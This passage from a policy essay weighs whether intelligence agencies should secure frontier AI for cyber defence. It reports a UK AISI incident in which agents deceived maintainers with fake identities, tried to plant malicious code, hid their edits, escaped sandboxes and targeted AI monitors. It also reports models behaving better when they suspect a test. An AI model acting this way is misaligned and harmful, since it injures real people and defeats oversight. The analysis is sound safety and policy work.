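To decide which statements deserve this effort, FDD recommends a method from the Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre. Engineers list the outcomes they can't accept, trace every path that leads to them and redesign the system to close those paths. FDD considers most agent failures to be "authority failures", in which somebody allowed the agent to do something it should never have been able to do. This view may understate the model's role, as a British test in the summer of 2026 suggests,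 but it directs engineers to the part of the problem they can solve. FDD accepts that the method works best for clearly defined scenarios and recommends pairing it with monitoring and human oversight.

### The British test of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was comparing two simulated networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. It gave agents a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and let them work alone. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

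In ten of the runs, agents took actions against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people files and messages meant to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One agent left public notes offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

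A human maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real harm. The behaviour started on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They caught the behaviour through general monitoring, because nobody had set up a system to watch the test while it ran.

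The institute attributes the behaviour mostly to the agents' persistence at a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the intended route look impossible. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training. These are partly faults in the test, which may weaken the episode as evidence about the models, but some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

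A clean record over a small number of runs also proves little. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs, but at 95 per cent confidence this still allows a failure rate of up to 6.6 per cent for the group. If each had about nine runs, the limit for any one of them would be around 28 per cent. These limits assume that the runs were independent, which was not true where agents used one another's accounts.

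Researchers at the institute later replayed the scenario in simulation and reported the results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. An agency that tests a model by asking it whether an action is wrong may therefore learn very little about what the model will do.

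UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but said more often that they were being tested. It is therefore unclear whether the models have become better behaved in general or only when they recognise a test. By contrast, UK AISI found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

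### How well state bodies contain what they test

The British institute is civilian, so its mistakes are only indirect evidence about intelligence agencies. But it is one of the most experienced government testers of frontier models, and it knew that agents could be hard to contain. In April 2026 it had described an agent in a sealed test environment, or "sandbox", that worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity despite countermeasures. Three weeks before the incident, it published an account of using frontier models to search its own research platform for faulty settings. Such a search would not have flagged the open internet connection, because the institute had chosen that setting.

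Limiting a program's access to what it needs is among the oldest ideas in computer security, and UK AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It admits that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Its engineers knew how to contain an agent, so better security skills alone would not have corrected the outdated decision about how much containment this test needed.

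The institute's response was fairly good. It made the incident public on 4 August, a week after discovering it. It also paused its riskiest hacking tests, as UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains, and strengthened its internet controls, real-time monitoring and test design before resuming most of the work around the end of September. The NCSC helped with this. A supporter of Aguirre's proposal might want something close to this arrangement, in which a civilian tester can call on an intelligence agency's engineers and still publish its own failures.

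Private testers had similar failures. Anthropic describes four incidents at one of its evaluation partners in which staff told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty setting connected it to the real internet. Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Google and Meta also disclosed models that got out of test environments and hacked real organisations or websites that summer. Many researchers at the companies thought hundreds or even thousands of such escapes were possible. On this evidence, the state body was no worse at containment than the industry, but the case for giving state bodies a special role depends on their being better.

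The American agencies responded in October with NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which is voluntary. The part on technical controls tells operators to:

- limit each agent's access to what its task requires;
- send any network traffic through a monitored gateway, preferably with a list of permitted destinations;
- use infrastructure once and then discard it, so that agents can't leave things for one another;
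- assume that agents will frequently find and exploit faulty settings and vulnerabilities.

These rules would have made the July incident much harder to carry out. A list of permitted sites might not have been enough if it included GitHub, but a gateway that let agents download files and blocked them from posting anything would have stopped the malicious code from reaching the project. The guidance cites established cybersecurity standards for nine of its ten technical controls, which is fairly good evidence that the agencies' skill carries over to containing agents. The tenth control, which has no such precedent, is to give agents clear instructions about the scope of their task, and it relies on the agents to follow them.

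The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent acts without direction from either its operator or an attacker. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection or a planted backdoor. The distinction helps investigators look for the right cause, but it may be hard to apply while an incident is happening. An operator who sees an agent sending files to a stranger has to stop it before knowing whether someone directed it to do so.

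Monitoring is probably the weakest part of current practice. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, the president of the testing group METR, told Congress in October that companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to watch the models they test, because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies caution against relying on AI alone and want operators to have both people and AI systems attack the controls before using them. An AI monitor has to read what the agent writes, so the agent can attempt prompt injection against it. In July Mythos 5 was already planting instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them.

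## Whether secure AI strengthens defence more than attack

The third premise is that if the agencies can guard a model's weights and keep an agent within its permissions, the secured AI will help people who defend society more than people who attack it. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software can find them for a criminal as easily as for the hospital. Security matters because it affects who can use the model and how soon, though it doesn't change what the model can do.

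Secure AI mostly gives defenders a head start in finding and repairing flaws, and that head start is probably short. According to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, most assessments suggest that China already has models with similar hacking ability or will develop them in slightly less than a year.

### Searching first

Defenders can search their own code for flaws before they release it, and can consult the design documents and the programmers, while an attacker often has only the finished program. Once a software company fixes a flaw, it can send the fix to every customer, but an attacker usually has to break into each customer separately.

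A program also contains a limited number of flaws. If defenders repair them faster than programmers add new ones, attackers will eventually find very few. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that researchers at Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence unit, expect the surge in published flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code. That depends on new code having fewer flaws, but some experts cited by CSIS warn that over 10 per cent of AI-generated code introduces new vulnerabilities.

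An attacker, however, needs only one flaw that still works. If a company repairs 990 of its 1,000 flaws, someone who knows one of the other ten can still get in. How much this matters depends on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. If their tools are similar, defenders will mostly repair the flaws that attackers would have found. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) identified 18 flaws that somebody had repaired before Anthropic reported them. Separate searches therefore do sometimes find the same flaw, though nobody seems to know how large the overlap is.

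Repair is also slower than discovery. Someone has to confirm the flaw, write a fix (a "patch") that doesn't break anything else, and release it, and then every user has to install it. The release helps attackers, who can compare the old version with the new one to see what changed. Cybersecurity Dive reports that hackers can now use AI to write an attack for a newly discovered flaw within minutes. In March 2026 the security company Mandiant said that patches came, on average, seven days after attacks.

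### Repairs in a contest

The best early evidence for the defenders comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams had to find and patch flaws in real open-source programs without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent). At the semi-final a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 per cent.

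The teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and spent about $152 on each task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote patches for 11 of them. DARPA then offered bonus prizes for work on important real software, and by March 2026 the teams had found 83 more flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

In DARPA's contest, the teams' systems fixed nearly as many flaws as they found. But the organisers knew where they had planted the flaws, so they could check patches quickly, and the teams didn't have to persuade anyone to install them. All seven teams also agreed to release their systems publicly, so attackers could use them too. DARPA bet that defenders would gain more from them than attackers would.

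### Repairs in the world

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a much larger test under ordinary conditions. Since April 2026, the company has given its partners access to its Mythos models so they can look for flaws in important software. It also searches open-source programs and reports the flaws to their maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, and the figures for 2 November show where the work slows down.

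| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without a review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The security company VulnCheck is much harsher. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that another 4,866 were with maintainers and not marked as fixed.

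Some of this criticism is unfair. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), from a German technology site, explains that Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a patch, while VulnCheck counted only ledger entries marked "fixed". Anthropic's figure was 421 when Garrity checked in September, so by that measure maintainers patched about 208 flaws in two months, not 15. VulnCheck also treated the 1,654 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people had already found those flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, which may explain some of its tone.

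Even on Anthropic's figures, maintainers had patched only about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. While they patched those 208 flaws, the models produced nearly 12,000 new candidate flaws. Anthropic describes human review as the "rate limiting step".

Maintainers also lose time to invalid reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a program that moves data across the internet, analysed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as critical or high and the maintainers 51.3 per cent, according to Garrity. Curl is only one project, and the outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the candidates they reviewed, though they reviewed only about a sixth of the total. KIberblick runs a small AI search for flaws and checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed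 the problems in 80 per cent of its 120 reports, which suggests that careful checking helps, at least on that scale.

The public count leaves out flaws that Glasswing's partners fix in their own products. In an early update, Anthropic reported that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had over five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These companies control their own code and employ engineers to fix it. Volunteer maintainers often lack the time and staff, so the same AI helps them less.

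AI could write the patches too, but it does this less reliably than the contest suggests. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as a success only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate. Their patches often blocked only some of the exploits, or passed the tests without fixing the cause. Newer models may do better, and six difficult flaws don't represent all flaws. But a bad patch can be worse than none, because people stop worrying about the flaw.

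### Which flaws attackers use

Attackers are not known to have exploited most published flaws. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded vulnerabilities by 13 November 2026. Another tracker counted slightly fewer, up from 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching, and found that the share attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 per cent.

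Because the number of flaws doubled, that steady 1.4 per cent share means the number exploited also doubled, from fewer than 700 to roughly 1,400, even though people sometimes cite the share as good news. Another measure is less worrying because it rose much more slowly than discovery. Hinton reported Talos's finding that published flaws rose by 105 per cent in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws, which includes only those CISA has confirmed were used in attacks, rose by 37 per cent. On both measures, attackers are using more flaws than before.

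Only a few of the flaws a vendor discloses may need urgent patching. Microsoft published about 100 security advisories a month before June 2026 and 1,415 in October, but attackers had already exploited only one of the October flaws. A customer who knew which one could have patched it first. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends setting patching priorities by evidence of exploitation, how exposed a system is and how much harm its failure would cause, instead of relying on a severity score.

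### What AI can do for an attacker

Counts of exploited flaws reflect recent attackers, most of whom didn't have the best models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AISI, December 2026) reports that two of those models, both from OpenAI, broke into a hardened, simulated company network without human help in every completed run. Nobody had deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

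The test favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. A company with a good security team might have noticed the intruder and shut it out. But many hospitals and water companies have nobody watching their networks at night, so for them the test may be fairly realistic.

Rushing to patch flaws before attackers exploit them also carries risks. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the NSA had a technology outage in November 2026, which the director of national intelligence attributed to urgent patching of flaws that AI had found. If urgent patching can disrupt the NSA's systems, a small hospital has good reason to test a patch before installing it, but the flaw stays open during testing.

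### When safeguards stop the defender

The safeguards that developers use to keep AI models from helping hackers can also block people responding to an attack. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) describes how, after the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, the company's staff tried to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Commercial models refused because the log was full of attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then used a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days.

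Ondrejka wants qualified defenders to have verified access to full-strength models, with a record of everything they do. His company sells AI planning software to the military and would benefit from looser access. He also admits that an intruder could steal a defender's credentials. Still, the episode counts against the third premise. Restricting a model helps defence only if it stops attackers more often than defenders, and in this case the defenders got help from the less restricted model.

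### A worked illustration

Invented numbers make it easier to see which measures help. Suppose people find 1,000 flaws a month in a country's important software and repair 300. The 700 left each month add up to 8,400 open flaws after a year. Suppose also that 1.4 per cent of flaws, or 14 of each month's 1,000, are dangerous, meaning that attackers will eventually use them. If repairers choose what to fix at random, about 118 of the 8,400 open flaws are dangerous.

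| Change to the illustration | Open after a year | Dangerous ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,400 | 118 |
| Find twice as many flaws | 20,400 | 286 |
| Repair twice as many | 4,800 | 67 |
| Repair 300 a month from a shortlist that catches 80 per cent of the dangerous flaws | 8,400 | 34 |
| Prevent a third of the flaws | 4,400 | 62 |

Finding more flaws makes the backlog of unrepaired flaws longer. The software is no worse, because the flaws were already there, but the list of known flaws becomes more valuable to steal. If AI doubled both the number of flaws found and the number repaired, the backlog would still double, to 16,800.

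Choosing well which flaws to repair first does the most for safety in the first year, although it doesn't shorten the backlog. It requires good information about what attackers are doing, which intelligence agencies collect. Filtering out false and duplicate reports gives repairers more time to fix real flaws. If they spend half their time on such reports, filtering them out would double the repair rate at no extra cost.

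Even if defenders eventually run out of flaws to fix, as some hope, the country could be exposed for more than five years first. Suppose the software in the illustration contained 20,000 flaws and programmers added no more. People would find the last one after 20 months, when they would have repaired 6,000. Repairing the other 14,000 would take almost four more years. CSIS similarly thinks AI can transform American defences, but only with deliberate effort, and expects severe vulnerability in the meantime.

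Shields that block attacks on a software flaw could make computers safer until someone repairs it. In November 2026 OpenAI and Cisco released Shirudo, a free tool that uses AI to write such shields for Linux computers without taking the computers out of service, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026). The shields don't shorten the backlog of repairs, and they stop only attacks that their rules recognise. But they may help a hospital that can't restart a machine right away.

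### What the state adds

The US government's main contribution is a clearinghouse for flaws. Section 2(d) of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, gave the Treasury 30 days to form one in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate searches to avoid duplicate work, confirm which flaws are real, and set priorities for repairing them and distributing the patches. Companies take part voluntarily.

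The clearinghouse opened in mid-July as the Gold Eagle Initiative. Experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive a month later disagreed about its value. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, thought it would have "real value if it is executed well", provided it checked reports, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected. She doubted it could coordinate the search for flaws, because outside researchers will keep searching whatever they like. Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor saw no need for it. He pointed out that Congress had already given CISA the job of raising awareness of flaws, before the administration cut the agency back.

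Several experts also thought the Treasury a strange choice, since it has no long-standing relationship with the people who find and fix flaws. Reports go to a system at Carnegie Mellon University whose operators, in Moussouris's view, don't have enough analysts for a programme of this size. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target". A spy who broke in would get a list of working attacks that the government had already checked. The NSA's part in the clearinghouse also raises the worry that the agency might keep some flaws for its own operations.

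Private groups have set up rivals, including one from IBM and Red Hat and another from the Linux Foundation. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes state-level initiatives too. But only the government could offer secret knowledge of what foreign services and criminal gangs are planning to attack, which is the information behind the shortlist in the illustration.

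There is little evidence yet of what Gold Eagle has achieved. At the launch, the White House said Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and ranking reports, according to WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*. The government does not appear to have published how many flaws Gold Eagle has helped repair or how much time it has saved. Moussouris had urged the government to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped".

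Hospitals and utilities need a different kind of help, since they mostly use software written by others. In the June order, the White House told CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable hacking models where appropriate. The order provided no new money. WaterISAC, through which water companies share warnings, takes part in Gold Eagle and passes useful information to its members. ARPA-H, the government's health research agency, helped run DARPA's contest. Its *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* presents the results as a benefit to medicine.

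A tool that finds flaws is of limited use to a water company with one computer technician and control equipment too old to patch, because a repair protects a system only once someone installs it. Such a company needs someone to install repairs, or to disconnect the equipment from the internet if there are none. CSIS wants Congress to pay for this sort of support and large technology companies to contribute expertise.

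### Rewriting old software

Rewriting a program in a safer language can remove a whole class of flaws, whereas patching removes them one at a time. Much of the world's basic software is written in C, a language from the 1970s that lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't touch. An attacker can often use such a mistake to take control. Rust is a newer language whose compiler, the software that turns code into a runnable program, rejects most of these mistakes before the program can run. DARPA's TRACTOR programme, announced in 2024, aims to translate C into Rust automatically. This is close to the item on Aguirre's list in which AI tools rewrite code already in use.

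The flaws found through Glasswing suggest how much memory-safe languages such as Rust could prevent. Anthropic has published details of about 95 officially catalogued flaws, and around two thirds are memory errors. The share across all software may be lower, since Anthropic searched a lot of C code. The other third includes flaws that let attackers log in without a password or forge certificates, and Rust programs can have those too. Rust also lets programmers switch off its checks in places. One of the memory errors was in Firecracker, Amazon's program for running virtual machines, which is written in Rust.

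A translated program has to do everything the old one did, including odd things that other programs rely on. Recent progress in automated proof might help most here. The old program defines what the new one should do, a definition that proofs about AI agents lack, so a translator can try to prove that the two behave identically except for the memory errors. The translator would still have to handle programs whose correct behaviour nobody wrote down.

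Rewriting old code can't replace patching in the next year or two, because attackers are already using the flaws in it, but it is a better answer to the backlog over ten years. Google's experience with Android suggests a way to start that takes less work. In 2024 the company reported that memory errors had fallen from 76 to 24 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in five years, mainly because its programmers wrote new code in safer languages and left most of the old code alone. The best candidates for a full rewrite are probably small programs that face the internet directly, where a single mistake does the most harm.

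### Biological and physical attacks

Aguirre wants a defence of society, and software is only part of that. A software repair costs almost nothing to copy, but most other defences have to be manufactured, delivered and put in place. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. AI could hardly have sped up the design much. Nearly all the delay was in trials and production, which a better model speeds up much less than design.

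Defending against an engineered disease would require early warning, for example from genetic sequencing of sewage. It would also require stockpiles of good masks, cleaner indoor air, and factories that can switch quickly to making a new vaccine. Companies that make DNA to order would have to check what their customers are buying. Public health agencies and private firms do most of this work, and an intelligence agency could add warnings about who is trying to build a weapon.

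Keeping AI secure may matter more in biology than in software. A programmer who repairs a flaw usually has to understand how to exploit it, so software defenders need much of the same help as attackers. Few doctors need instructions for making a virus more dangerous, so a developer can refuse such requests with less harm to defence, provided nobody steals the model's weights and removes the refusals. Delaying attackers by a few months also helps less in biology, because defenders can't use that time to fix the human body's weaknesses as they would fix flaws in software.

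A defender has to stop each drone or missile separately. A Patriot interceptor costs millions of dollars, while the attack drones that Russia has launched at Ukrainian cities cost tens of thousands each. AI can help defenders spot and aim at these drones, but it can also help the drones find their targets. The balance will depend heavily on whether someone can build interceptors as cheaply as drones. The armed forces have more experience with this manufacturing problem than the NSA, and securing an AI model does little to solve it.

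## Whether agencies that also attack will put defence first

A head start in finding flaws protects the public only if the finders report them. The NSA often has a reason not to, because it breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones. It can now use the same AI for both jobs. In August DiMolfetta relayed a New York Times report that NSA staff were using Anthropic's Mythos model to test the defences of US military networks, and were also evaluating how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

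The two duties conflict because friends and enemies use the same products. Suppose an NSA analyst finds a flaw in Windows that lets an outsider take over a computer, and both a ministry in Moscow and a hospital in Ohio run the flawed version. If the agency tells Microsoft, the patch will soon reach all customers, including the ministry. If it keeps quiet, it can read the ministry's files, but anyone else who finds the flaw can attack the hospital. This problem was smaller in the Second World War, when the two sides used different cipher machines, so British codebreakers could attack the German one without exposing British messages.

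American officials have used the phrase "nobody but us" for weaknesses they think they can safely keep secret because exploiting them takes a giant computer or rare mathematical skill. AI makes that judgement much riskier, since anyone who can pay for a frontier model now gets some of that skill.

### How the United States decides which flaws to keep

The US government makes these decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which an "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome. The process got little attention until April 2014, when Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known for at least two years about Heartbleed, a bug that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. The NSA denied it. The White House then described roughly how it made such decisions, and in November 2017 it published a charter for the process.

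Under the charter, an agency that finds a new flaw submits it and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. Other agencies have five working days to declare a stake. A review board then tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board chooses disclosure, the government normally tells the product's maker within seven working days. If it chooses secrecy, it reconsiders the decision every year.

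Ten bodies sit on the board: the departments of Defense, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and the Treasury, the White House budget office, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA takes part through the Department of Defense and also runs the secretariat. Members consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, and whether the maker would fix it and customers would install the fix. They weigh this against the flaw's value to spies, police and soldiers. They also consider how relations with companies and other governments would change if people learned that the US government had known about the flaw.

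Important exceptions apply when agreements with foreign partners or "sensitive operations" restrict what the board may disclose. The agency that holds the flaw then keeps its own record and reports to the board's chair. The security expert Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, thinks the process favours secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption. The charter does mention flaws in cryptographic functions that the NSA has certified or approved, but it makes the NSA responsible for submitting them.

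Outsiders learn very little about the results. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its review, but not whether it had used them first. Figures released in 2025 showed that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, but not how many it kept. A president can change the charter without Congress, and as of 2026 no public replacement seems to exist. The charter put the White House cybersecurity coordinator, or an equivalent successor, in charge of the process, and the White House abolished the coordinator's post in 2018.

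The design also depends on flaws arriving slowly. A board that needs ten bodies to agree could handle a few dozen a year, but probably not the thousands that a frontier model might find for an intelligence agency. The security company Rapid7 has called for updates to the process as part of wider reforms for handling flaws found by AI.

### How long a secret lasts

The risk of keeping a flaw secret depends heavily on how soon somebody else finds it. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 flaws that a private group had collected for hacking tools. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), they estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 per cent of such a stockpile within a year. If that rate is constant, the chance that outsiders find and disclose any one flaw within three years is 1 − 0.943³, or about 16 per cent. If AI raised the yearly rate to 50 per cent,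 that chance would be 87.5 per cent.

The 50 per cent is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured the rate with current models. Estimates differed even before AI. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, found that 15 to 20 per cent of the flaws it examined in browsers, Android and other widely used software were independently rediscovered within a year.

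These rates affect whether an agency should keep a flaw secret. Suppose a secret flaw provides intelligence worth *V* a year, but would do harm *H* to the agency's own society if an enemy found it. If the yearly chance of that happening is *p*, secrecy is better than disclosure only while *V* is greater than *p* × *H*.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Chance over three years | Time until the odds are even | Harm above which disclosure is better |
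|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 per cent | 16 per cent | 12 years | 17.5 times the yearly value |
| 20 per cent | 49 per cent | 3 years | 5 times |
| 50 per cent | 87.5 per cent | 1 year | 2 times |

Ablon and Bogart's rate is an imperfect stand-in for *p* because they counted only discoveries that became public, after which the maker can usually repair the flaw. An enemy who finds a flaw and keeps it secret does more damage, and researchers cannot count those cases. If there were also a 5 per cent chance each year that someone stole the flaw from the agency, the lower rate in the table would give a 28 per cent chance of losing the secret within three years.

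If other people found 50 per cent of secret flaws each year, secrecy would rarely be worthwhile for a flaw in software that the country's own hospitals and banks use. It could still be worthwhile for a flaw in a radio that only a foreign army buys, because *H* is close to zero. AI may also reduce *V*, since an agency that can find a replacement within a week loses little by disclosing a flaw. The repair backlog weakens the case for disclosure somewhat, because telling a maintainer who has no time to write a patch protects nobody yet. An annual review would be too slow, because other people would have found half the secret flaws before the board looked at them again.

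A state that expects a short conflict may still want to keep flaws secret. Even if the chance of losing a flaw is 50 per cent a year, it is only about 16 per cent over three months, the same as over three years at RAND's rate. A military planner who needs to disable an enemy's air defences in the first week of a war can't count on finding a suitable flaw that week, and might accept a large risk at home to have one ready.

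This argument works best when the planner knows roughly when the war will start. If the date is unknown, the agency has to keep replacing the flaws it loses. To keep ten working flaws in stock, it would need about seven new ones a year at the 50 per cent rate, or about one every 20 months at RAND's. Meanwhile, its own society would remain exposed to all ten. The argument might justify a small stock with an expiry date on each flaw, but it is a poor argument for keeping flaws by default.

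### The NSA's record with encryption

Encryption is a good test of the fourth premise because the NSA both makes and breaks codes, and some of its old decisions are now public. A declassified internal NSA history records that in the 1970s the agency helped IBM strengthen the tables that scramble data in the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for banks and other civilian users. The agency also tried to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so DES had 1/256 as many as a 64-bit version would have had.

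Many outsiders suspected that the NSA had hidden a backdoor in the tables. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a method of breaking ciphers by tracking how small changes to a message alter the result, and DES turned out to resist it unusually well. IBM's designers had known the method since 1974 and had kept it secret at the NSA's request. The agency had therefore helped to make a cipher that was very hard to break by mathematical analysis, but that a large enough computer could break. At first few organisations other than the NSA could have afforded such a computer. By 1998 a civil liberties group had built one for less than $250,000, and it found a key in 56 hours.

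The NSA's conduct looks worse in the case of Dual_EC, a method of generating the random numbers from which computers make keys. NIST adopted it as a standard in 2006. The generator uses two published points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. At each step it holds a secret number *s*, outputs most of the digits of a number taken from the point *sQ*, and calculates its next secret from *sP*. Whoever chose the points could have made *P* equal to *dQ* for some secret number *d*, so that *sP* equals *d* × *sQ*. Anyone who knows *d* can try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits to recover *sQ*, multiply it by *d* to get *sP*, and predict all the generator's later output.

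Two Microsoft researchers pointed out this possibility in 2007. In 2013 the New York Times reported, from documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had become the standard's sole editor. NIST withdrew the standard in 2014. Nobody outside the agency has proved that it knows *d*. But the design allowed a backdoor that only one party could use, and an intruder could become that party by replacing the point *Q*. Juniper, a maker of network equipment, used Dual_EC in its firewalls with a different *Q*. In 2015 the company discovered that intruders had altered its code. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced Juniper's *Q* with another, which probably let them decrypt customers' traffic.

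EternalBlue, a tool for taking over Windows computers through their file-sharing software, is the clearest example of harm from a flaw that the NSA kept secret. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft only after learning that its tools had been stolen. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, the thieves published EternalBlue a month later, and on 12 May someone used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. The late warning still helped, because anyone who installed the patch in the 59 days before the attack was safe from EternalBlue, but an earlier warning would have given hospitals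 years to install it.

Some evidence favours the NSA. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates, even though the flaw would have been valuable for spying, and let the company credit it publicly. A long-standing suspicion has also weakened. Elliptic-curve standards adopted in 2000 rely on "seed" numbers that the NSA supplied without explanation. Critics feared that it had tried seed after seed until one produced a curve with a secret weakness. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that its model had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reproduced the result. If the NSA had searched a huge number of seeds for a bad one, it probably wouldn't have ended up with these, so a backdoor is now much less plausible.

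The NSA has often strengthened public encryption against everyone else while keeping, or seeming to keep, a way in for itself, so the record doesn't show either constant sabotage or reliable protection. Outsiders waited about 15 years to learn that the DES tables were sound, and 26 to learn where the seeds came from.

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

Most encryption on the web depends on either RSA or elliptic curves, both of which a large quantum computer could break. Governments had therefore already begun moving slowly to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics. An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 gave agencies until 2030 and 2031 to convert their most important systems and until 2035 to finish.

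On 2 December the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and CISA confirmed in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". On the same day the NSA told owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately. It already had a deadline of 1 January for new algorithms, as Otto (2026) noted in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

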